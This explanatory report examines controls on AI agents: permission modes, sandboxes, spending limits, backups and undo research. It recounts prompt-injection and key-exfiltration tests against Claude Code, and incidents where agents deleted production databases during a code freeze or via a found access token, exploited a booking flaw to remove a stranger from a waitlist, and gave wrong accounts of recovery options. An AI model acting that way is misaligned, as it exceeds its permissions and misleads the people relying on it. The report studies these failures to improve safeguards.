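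In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

### The default and the advice

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers, and the announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. Within months, on 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week.

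By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions without a person present start in manual mode. In those sessions, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

Anthropic still advises that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is compatible with the new default because the company compared auto mode with an average user who clicks through prompts. In March it had acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

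A rough calculation shows when the extra review is worth the cost. Suppose one database update in 1,000 would cause $500,000 of damage, and the classifier misses 17% of the bad ones. That leaves $85 of expected loss per update. An engineer who catches 80% of the bad updates the classifier misses would save $68 per update, which justifies a $15 review. One who catches 5%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the commands its classifier had missed, would save about $4. The engineer therefore needs better information than the classifier had, such as a preview of which records will change.

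The default applies automatically, but the advice works only if the user notices that a session has moved from ordinary code to a live system. Auto mode's rules help by blocking production deployments and database migrations that the user hasn't specifically requested. But a user who asks for a specific deployment may clear that block without reading the deployment command.

Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article make their own exceptions. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples don't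 show how common such habits are. But most official and commercial lists of actions that need approval also include production changes and messages to other people.

A team can write an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code prompt a person for matching commands even in auto mode, so the team doesn't have to rely on each developer to remember to switch modes. Anthropic suggests this for teams that want a person to approve every push or pull request. The rule matches the wording of a command, so it can miss one written differently. For a firmer checkpoint, Anthropic recommends a script that inspects the whole command.

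## Permissions, sandboxes and spending limits

Permissions limit in advance which actions an agent can carry out, while a human reviewer or an action classifier judges an action after the agent has proposed it. If a support agent's database account can read orders but not delete them, a command to delete one fails whether the agent made a mistake, followed a prompt injection or did what a customer asked.

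Developers can set this limit in the agent's tools or, more safely, in the account it uses. An agent without a delete tool may still be able to write a short program that deletes the order. If the account doesn't have permission to delete orders, that program will fail unless the agent has found someone else's password.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the whole web because it already has current software documentation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

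Restricting agents' access sometimes makes them less useful. Stability Solutions, a technology company described in IMDA's framework, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate teams. If engineers are planning an upgrade, for example, the agents tell them about marketing activities it could disrupt. The company's public-facing agent gets only a dataset that the internal agents select, so this limit depends partly on their judgement. Employees also check outsiders' messages before the public-facing agent receives them.

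### Why an instruction is a weaker limit

An instruction such as "never delete an order" has the same weakness as an approval rule that exists only in the prompt, because other text in the model's input, such as a customer's pleas or hidden instructions, can lead the model to disregard it. Permission checks in software don't depend on that text, so its wording can't change the result.

IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block a tool or make it read-only. If an agent must follow steps in a set order, IMDA recommends building that order into the workflow. A system rule can also be the same for everyone, unlike prompt rules, which tend to differ from one user to the next.

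Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt looked like routine work but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user.

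An approval prompt might not have helped either, because the approver would have been the employee who fell for the trick. A network rule that blocks unknown addresses would stop the theft no matter who asked for it, and so would a file permission that stops the agent from reading the keys.

Fixed rules can't express every limit. For example, no permission setting can define an offensive reply to a customer, and IMDA accepts that a model may be better at detecting harmful content. IMDA recommends adding more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

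### OpenClaw's inherited access

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, has very broad access unless its user restricts it. According to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), it inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. If an accountant installs it to schedule meetings, it can also open the payroll files and any access keys stored on the computer. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access.

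OpenClaw may also accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. A colleague who isn't allowed to see the payroll could ask the accountant's agent for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access uses an agent that has more. IMDA's framework says users shouldn't give an agent more access than they have themselves, but the accountant's agent already meets that rule, so the company also has to restrict who can give the agent instructions.

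IMDA recommends separate agents for separate jobs, such as one for the calendar and one for coding, each with its own accounts. It also suggests keeping passwords away from the agent. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real password. The agent then can't leak the password, though it can still misuse whatever the service lets it reach.

The kill switch, the rules for outgoing traffic and the logs should be on a system the agent can't change. Otherwise, the agent could remove a network rule that blocks its task.

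### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to calculate and pay its monthly wages. As IMDA describes the system, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential before each pay cycle. The credential is valid only for that cycle and sets four limits:

- the employee records the agent can access;
- the government-mandated contribution rates;
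- the thresholds, categories and daily caps for expense claims;
- the maximum for the combined bank transfer, which is base salary plus a buffer.

Every action passes through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that other software can't read or alter. The environment checks each action against the credential before it runs and blocks any that fall outside the limits. The agent works with reference codes, while salaries and bank account numbers stay inside the environment, so a prompt injection can't get the agent to reveal them.

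The director makes several decisions in advance that a reviewer would otherwise make during the pay run.

| Decision | If a person approved each step | With the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Whose records to open | A reviewer answers each request | The director lists the records |
| Which contribution rate to use | A reviewer checks the calculation | The director sets the rate |
| Whether an expense is too large | A reviewer reads the claim | The director sets the caps |
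| Whether the total is too high | A reviewer approves the transfer | The director sets the maximum |
| Whether a small claim is genuine | A reviewer can ask for the receipt | The agent decides |

The director sets the maximum before the agent has produced a figure, so a wrong figure can't influence the decision. Setting limits also takes one careful session a month instead of dozens of approval prompts. But the director approves only the limits, and never sees the payments that the agent will make within them.

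Suppose base salaries total $200,000 and the director adds a 5% buffer, for a maximum of $210,000. If the correct payroll that month is $204,000, the agent could overpay by up to $6,000. A 1% buffer would reduce the possible overpayment, but it would also block the correct payroll and delay wages. Past payrolls can help the director choose a buffer, though an unusual month may still need a new credential.

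Some errors could also stay within the limits. The agent might accept the same $80 taxi receipt twice, or pay an employee who left last week but is still on the director's list. If a fraudster had changed an employee's bank details before the cycle began, the right salary could go to the wrong account. And if the director enters a contribution rate of 12% instead of 21%, the hardware will enforce the wrong rate for everyone.

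A short approval step just before the transfer could catch some of these errors. The reviewer would need only a list of changes since last month, such as new employees, leavers and new bank details. Most months that list would be short enough to read properly.

A credential like Terminal 3's could also be useful between companies. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would let an agent prove which organisation it represents and what authority it has. A supplier could use one to check whether a purchasing agent is authorised to place a $10,000 order, but not whether the buyer needs the goods.

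### Spending limits

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can lose, even if every payment it makes is wrong. The maximum loss depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed and how many agents have their own limit:

maximum loss = limit per day × days until someone notices × number of agents

If five agents can each spend $500 a day and nobody checks the accounts for 14 days, the company could lose $35,000. A shared limit of $500 a day would reduce that to $7,000, and also checking the accounts every day would reduce it to $500. If a lower limit would block normal purchases, the company can get the same protection by checking more often.

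Small payments can add up even when each one is capped, so a company also needs to limit how many an agent makes. It could use rate limits, which IMDA suggests for preventing excessive tool use.

A limit on payment amounts can't distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one of the same size. A $480 payment to the office printer's supplier and a $480 payment to a fraudster with a similar name are both within a $500 limit. Restricting the agent to approved suppliers would stop the payment to the fraudster, but the agent could still pay an approved supplier for paper that never arrived, or pay the same invoice twice.

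Software can catch some of these cases by comparing each invoice with earlier payments and the company's orders. The person who ordered the work usually has to judge whether the supplier did it well enough to be paid.

Some payment systems ask for consent even when an agent already has permission to pay. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes first live agentic transaction in Singapore with DBS and UOB* describes an agent that booked a ride to Changi Airport. Mastercard issues each agent its own payment token, but the system still obtains the consumer's explicit consent before the purchase. Terminal 3's director, by contrast, authorises a month of work at once. Consent for each purchase suits an occasional taxi ride, where the traveller can easily check the date and destination, but it would be slow for hundreds of expense claims.

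### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox restricts everything the agent runs inside it. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025. File isolation limits which folders the agent can read or change, and network isolation limits which servers it can contact. The operating system applies both limits to any program the agent starts, so a script written by the agent cannot delete the user's photographs if they are outside the folders that the agent can change.

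Network isolation and file isolation depend on each other. Without network isolation, an attacker could use the agent to send out any secret files it can read. An agent without file isolation could gain network access by changing the files that control the sandbox.

A sandbox doesn't protect what the agent needs for its work, because an agent that can edit a project can also ruin it. Anthropic says Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option prevents the agent from deleting a contract, but the agent may still be able to replace the contract's text with nonsense.

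Sandboxes also block useful work. By default, the code editor Zed stops its agent from making network requests, writing outside the project or changing the folder that holds the project's version history. The agent can edit code and run local tests, but it needs permission to download a missing software library or save a change to that history.

Approving a website for one purpose can let an agent do more than the user intended. If a company approves a file-sharing site so that its agent can download a template, the agent may also be able to upload customer records there. Anthropic now treats approval of a domain as permission to use every function available through it. A stricter setup also controls what the agent does on the approved site. In the web version of Claude Code, a separate service checks each code upload and can restrict it to one branch.

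### The effect on approval prompts

Sandboxing reduces permission prompts because the agent needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. In its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic measured 84% fewer prompts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Most of the remaining requests were for internet access.

The two figures count different things in different products, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Both also come from companies promoting the feature, and neither measures how much harm the sandbox prevented. Still, a large drop is plausible, since most of a coding agent's work is editing and testing files in one folder.

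A sandbox is a better way to reduce approval prompts than telling the agent to stop asking, because it also limits the damage a command can do. A stored approval for a test command, for example, removes the prompt but leaves the command just as dangerous. In *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor says it chose a sandbox without network access over extremely detailed lists of allowed commands.

Yan's experiment suggests that people may not read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. But the prompts that remain are about actions that could affect something outside the sandbox, so they are more worth reading.

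### How permissions loosen in use

Users often grant more access than they need to because each prompt interrupts their work. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were "essentially equivalent in practice".

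The 43% had allowed every command that starts a programming language such as Python. A developer might create this rule after approving the same harmless script 20 times. But a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the rule lets the agent do almost anything the developer's account can do. The rule would be much less dangerous inside a sandbox.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. The share of active users who had in effect allowed unrestricted execution is 48% on the first reading and about 24% on the second. Either figure is high for a product that at the time required approval for most commands by default.

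Other figures from June show the same habit. Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode, which skips permission checks, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some may have done so only once, or for a narrow and safe command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is stronger evidence of the habit. Auto mode has since become the default, so this share may have fallen.

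Auto mode ignores these very broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If an engineer leaves auto mode to review production changes by hand, an old rule for Python could let the agent run a script on the live system without asking. The engineer should delete such rules before switching.

AWS cautions that a person who gives an agent lasting approval exercises judgement once, when granting it, instead of before each action. Terminal 3's credential also works this way, but it expires after one pay cycle and covers a defined set of records and amounts. AWS advises against wildcard grants, which cover every future command of some type and have no such limits.

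A lasting grant deserves more scrutiny than a single approval. If a reviewer mistakenly approves a pattern that matches 1,000 refunds, the mistake can happen 1,000 times, instead of once, before anyone looks at the rule again. Yet prompts often offer both "yes" and "yes, don't ask again", and a tired user has good reason to choose the second.

### Upkeep and misconfiguration

Permissions also need updating as jobs and systems change. An agent that helped with a database move in March may still have administrator access in October. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials that expire when the job is done and rechecking permissions at every request.

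The agencies illustrate the second point with a customer-support agent that received broad access when it started and kept using it without further checks. An attacker who took over its scheduling tool could use sensitive account functions, then move to the agents that handled billing and refunds. Checking permissions at each request could have stopped this, but only if the permission rules were correct and up to date.

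Expiry dates require someone to renew access, but that person can do so without thinking. If Terminal 3's director issues each month's credential by copying the last one, a former employee's record could stay on the list for years. Showing the director what has changed since the last credential would make a careless renewal less likely.

Current permission systems also suit people better than agents. IMDA notes that they usually grant fixed access to one identifiable user, while an agent may work for several people with different rights or create other agents to help it. Suppose a manager and an intern share an assistant. Giving it the manager's access exposes confidential files to the intern, but limiting it to what the intern can see makes it much less useful to the manager. The assistant needs permissions that change with the person asking, and standards for this are still developing.

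A sandbox can fail because of a weakness in its design. IMDA warns that basic containers, a common way to isolate software, may not be enough because they share the core of the operating system and programs can sometimes escape them. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, which may make it hard for buyers to judge a product's isolation.

Good isolation can also hide problems. Security teams asked Anthropic why their software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one. The virtual machine's isolation was blocking it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

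Companies that build these controls also make mistakes in them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that files could leave Cowork's sandbox through an approved domain, and that a downloaded project could run code in Claude Code before the user agreed to trust the project.

A setting can also look correct but have no effect. IMDA notes that a network rule may fail because of another setting in the underlying system, and recommends asking the agent before launch to attempt forbidden actions. With a $500 spending limit, a tester could have the agent try to pay $501 from a test account, then try two payments of $300. If both $300 payments go through, the limit applies to each payment, not the total.

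## Undo, backups and delayed execution

An agent can make mistakes within its permissions. One that is allowed to delete duplicate customer records might also delete a record that has no duplicate. But if staff can restore that record within minutes, they can let the agent work through the duplicates alone and check the results afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the ability to reverse a task afterwards as one of the points where people keep control, along with approval and live monitoring.

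### Ways to make an action recoverable

| Method | What it gives back | An action that could then run before review |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, which keeps earlier versions of a file | The old text, with a record of who changed it | Editing a project's code |
| Snapshot or backup | A whole disk or database as it was at one moment | Updating 5,000 product prices |
| Soft deletion, which hides an item for a while before erasing it | The item, until the grace period ends | Deleting a duplicate customer record |
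| Dry run, which shows an action's effect without carrying it out | Nothing, because nothing has changed yet | Renaming files in bulk, if the preview stays within set limits |
| Delayed sending | The chance to cancel before anyone receives the message | Answering a routine delivery question |
| Staged release, which starts with a few customers | The old version for everyone else, who never saw the new one | Rewriting a help page |
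| Compensating action, such as a refund | Roughly the earlier position, at a cost | Charging a card for a small order |

With version control, staff can reverse one edit and keep the rest, but restoring a backup erases every change made since it was taken. If an agent sets the wrong prices at 3 p.m. and the company restores last night's database, it also loses the day's orders. Staff can avoid this by restoring the backup to a separate database and copying back only the prices, but that takes longer and needs someone who knows how.

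A snapshot is often on the same storage as the live data, so it is quick to restore but is lost if the agent deletes that storage. A backup in a separate place takes longer to restore but survives the deletion.

A dry run helps only if a person or a program checks the preview. If a person checks it, that is still an approval step, though a better-informed one. Software can check simple limits, such as whether a clean-up would remove more than 50 records.

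If nobody reviews an email, it should stay unsent when it requires approval, but it goes out when it is only delayed by ten minutes. A delay therefore suits messages that would do little harm if wrong, and it adds protection only if someone watches the queue.

A staged release limits how many people a mistake reaches. If a company shows an agent's new returns page to 1% of its 50,000 visitors, 500 people see any error before the company decides whether to continue. This works for mistakes that produce quick complaints, but probably not for a wrong tax rate that customers discover months later.

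Compensation is the least exact way to undo an action. A refund reverses a wrong $90 charge but not the overdraft fee that the charge caused. The agent could also get the refund wrong, so a company that lets an agent charge cards without approval shouldn't assume that the agent can also correct its mistakes without approval.

### When the agent can act first

These methods can move an action from "approve first" to "proceed and review later" under four conditions:

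- Someone notices the error while recovery is still possible.
- The backup is somewhere the agent can't change or delete.
- Staff have tested the restoration.
- Nothing outside the system has acted on the result.

The time allowed for recovery has to be longer than the time between human checks. Dayos audits its agent's routine tickets every two weeks, so a 48-hour grace period on deletions would usually expire before the audit. The company would need a longer grace period or an earlier alert.

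When one action triggers several others, the shortest deadline for undoing any of them applies to the whole set. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a command-line system run by a language model, suggests that every service return its conditions for undoing an action, including any time limit. If an agent books a hotel with free cancellation for 24 hours and a flight with free cancellation for two hours, the traveller has two hours to cancel the whole trip for free.

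Staff can test a backup by restoring it to a spare system, checking that the data is complete and timing the process. The Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* lost a season's finished edit in 2026 after its backup system failed. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the raw footage survived, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent for the deletion and the broadcaster blamed human factors, but a working backup would have saved the edit in either case.

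How reliable recovery has to be depends on what a review would otherwise achieve. Suppose a bulk update has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. An error that nobody reverses costs $20,000, and reversing one costs $200 in staff time. A $2 review in advance would catch 80% of errors. If q is the share of the remaining errors that staff notice and reverse in time, then:

average damage per error = (1 − q) × $20,000 + q × $200

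| Errors reversed in time (q) | Average damage per error | Expected loss that one review avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | $80.00 |
| 90% | $2,180 | $8.72 |
| 99% | $398 | $1.59 |

With these invented figures, the company should keep the review until it can reverse about 98.5% of errors. An untested backup is unlikely to meet that standard. But if reviewers catch only 14% of errors, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the threshold falls to about 87%. Companies with inattentive reviewers therefore have more reason to spend money on recovery.

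### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted data from his production database.

When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, Replit told him that its rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, but Lemkin credited the rollback in his post, as did the engineer Vanlightly in an essay on the incident.

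Lemkin suspected that the agent either made up its answer or didn't know what the platform could do. An agent's statement about recovery can be wrong, like any other model output, so the user should check it against the platform's documentation or ask the company's staff. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data that he could restore with a rollback.

Replit, quoted by The Stack, says a rollback includes "any database changes and AI conversation context". A user can therefore recover a deleted table but may lose legitimate work done since the restore point, along with the conversation that shows what the agent did. Both are worth saving before a rollback.

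Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback systems and added a mode in which the agent only plans. The separation probably protects users most, because recovery matters less if an agent working on a test version can't reach the live data.

### PocketOS and the missing backups

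PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, recovered much more slowly in 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups with one call to Railway, its cloud provider. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was working on a problem in staging, a test copy of the system. It found an access token on the user's computer that worked for everything in the Railway account, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. The volume also held the backups, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The newest copy Crane could recover himself was three months old, so PocketOS began rebuilding bookings by hand from payments, calendars and emails. Computing's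 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

Railway already had soft deletion, but only in its dashboard. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident by Abdelwahab, explains that someone who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once.

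Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. But the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and Railway's first messages suggested that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. PocketOS could not have restored it without Railway's help, so PocketOS had no control over how long recovery took.

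A late recovery also creates extra work. If a business restores a three-month-old backup and keeps taking bookings, staff have to merge the new bookings into the recovered database when it arrives. Replacing one database with the other would lose either the old bookings or the new ones.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and now delays deletion of backups too. These changes would have made this mistake easy to reverse. But soft deletion protects only against the commands it covers. If an agent emptied every table without deleting the volume, the delay would not apply, and the company would still need a backup to recover the data.

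### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user, Andrew, was trying OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. NDTV reported that the agent had already booked him into a class months earlier than the gym allowed. He then asked whether there was a way to move up the waiting list for another class.

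The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It told Andrew that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", that the cancellation had gone through, and that he had moved from fourth place to third. Andrew asked it to put the person back. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent said it couldn't and that the person would have to rejoin the list.

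A dry run would have shown, without removing anyone, whether the cancellation was possible. The agent instead carried out the cancellation on a real person and called it a test. Telling an agent to "test first" may lead it to experiment on live records, so developers need to provide a preview mode or a dummy account.

The agent could cancel a place but could not restore one. Before treating an action as reversible, a company should check that the agent, or someone available at the time, can undo it and restore the original details. Here, that would have meant restoring the person's position at the front of the queue as well as the booking. If the person rejoined at the end and missed the class, correcting the list afterwards wouldn't help.

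Andrew had only asked whether he could move up, so a prompt reading "Cancel another customer's place?" would probably have stopped the agent. The Directorate recommends human review and approval especially when an agent may deal with outside services or other users.

### What a rollback can't restore

Rolling back a system can't make disclosed information secret again. If an agent publishes a customer list for 20 minutes, removing the page doesn't delete any copies that visitors made. A company can partly remedy some leaks, for example by replacing a leaked password so that the old one stops working, but it can't change a patient's leaked diagnosis.

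Once someone has read a message, the sender can only send a correction. That may be enough if the message gave a wrong delivery date, but not if it mistakenly rejected a job applicant who accepted another job the next day.

A company can often cancel a payment before it settles, but afterwards it usually needs the recipient or a bank to cooperate. *NaSh* notes that some services can undo an action but not the payment for it. For example, an agent that rents the wrong server can shut it down, but the company may still owe the first month's rent.

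Restoring data also doesn't undo what happened to other people while it was missing. If a rental firm can't find a booking on Friday, a family may miss its holiday even if the database is back by Monday. The people harmed are often not the ones who lost the data, so a company may underestimate the harm if it counts only its own recovery costs.

Delayed sending and dry runs can help with disclosures, large payments and decisions about other people because they work before the action takes effect outside the system. Backups help only afterwards, so a company with good backups still needs approval for these actions or a delay that someone actively monitors.

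### Research on undo for agents

Databases have long used transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) applies the idea to a whole agent task. The agent changes a temporary copy of the local data, while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. The system checks the combined result before it applies the changes and releases the actions in the outbox.

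This check can catch a leak that rules for single tools miss, such as an email to a supplier that summarises a confidential contract. But an agent can't get a reply to a message still in the outbox, so longer tasks have to release some of their effects early.

Other systems let the agent act but prepare to reverse its actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM plans compensating actions at the start and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS records each action so that an undo agent can reverse it. *POLAR* objects that people can audit these recoveries only after the original action has run. Its own system searches for a recovery path before an action runs and rejects actions that are not reversible enough.

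*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some of the agent's outside effects. An agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice may pay it again, though a separate record of irreversible actions can prevent this. The agent may also repeat the mistake that made the rollback necessary, so *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its environment together but keeps information from the failed attempt.

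Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file. They used four versions of the file, and each method gave the same result on all four.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague changed another paragraph | Restored, but the colleague's work was lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
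| A colleague changed the same line | Restored, but the colleague's work was lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Merging removed the agent's edit without damage in 8 of 12 cases, and each of the other methods did so in 4. The researchers chose the cases to expose problems, so these figures aren't estimates of how often recovery works in practice. Both cautious methods avoided destroying anyone's work, but they sometimes needed a person to finish the recovery.

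Version control had a similar problem. In one test, an agent saved a change, a colleague added another, and the researchers then used a standard Git command to undo the agent's change. The command removed the colleague's change from the branch's history and kept the agent's. Checking first that the agent's change was still the latest prevented this. In the database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added later.

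Few of the tools that agents use have an easy undo. In their draft ratings of 203 tools that change something, Waghmare and Sufi rate 31 as restorable and 18 as compensable (24% together), and 115 as irreversible. The ratings are deliberately cautious, and nobody has independently confirmed them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and says that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

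Saving a copy before each eligible file change also removed very few approval prompts in Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs. Only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a private, restorable copy. All 15 restored exactly in simulation, but they removed only one of the 1,904 prompts in harmless runs. The other 14 removed prompts were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. In some of those runs, a prompt might have been the user's first chance to notice the attack, so a company that stops asking about restorable edits should still use software to check for suspicious ones.
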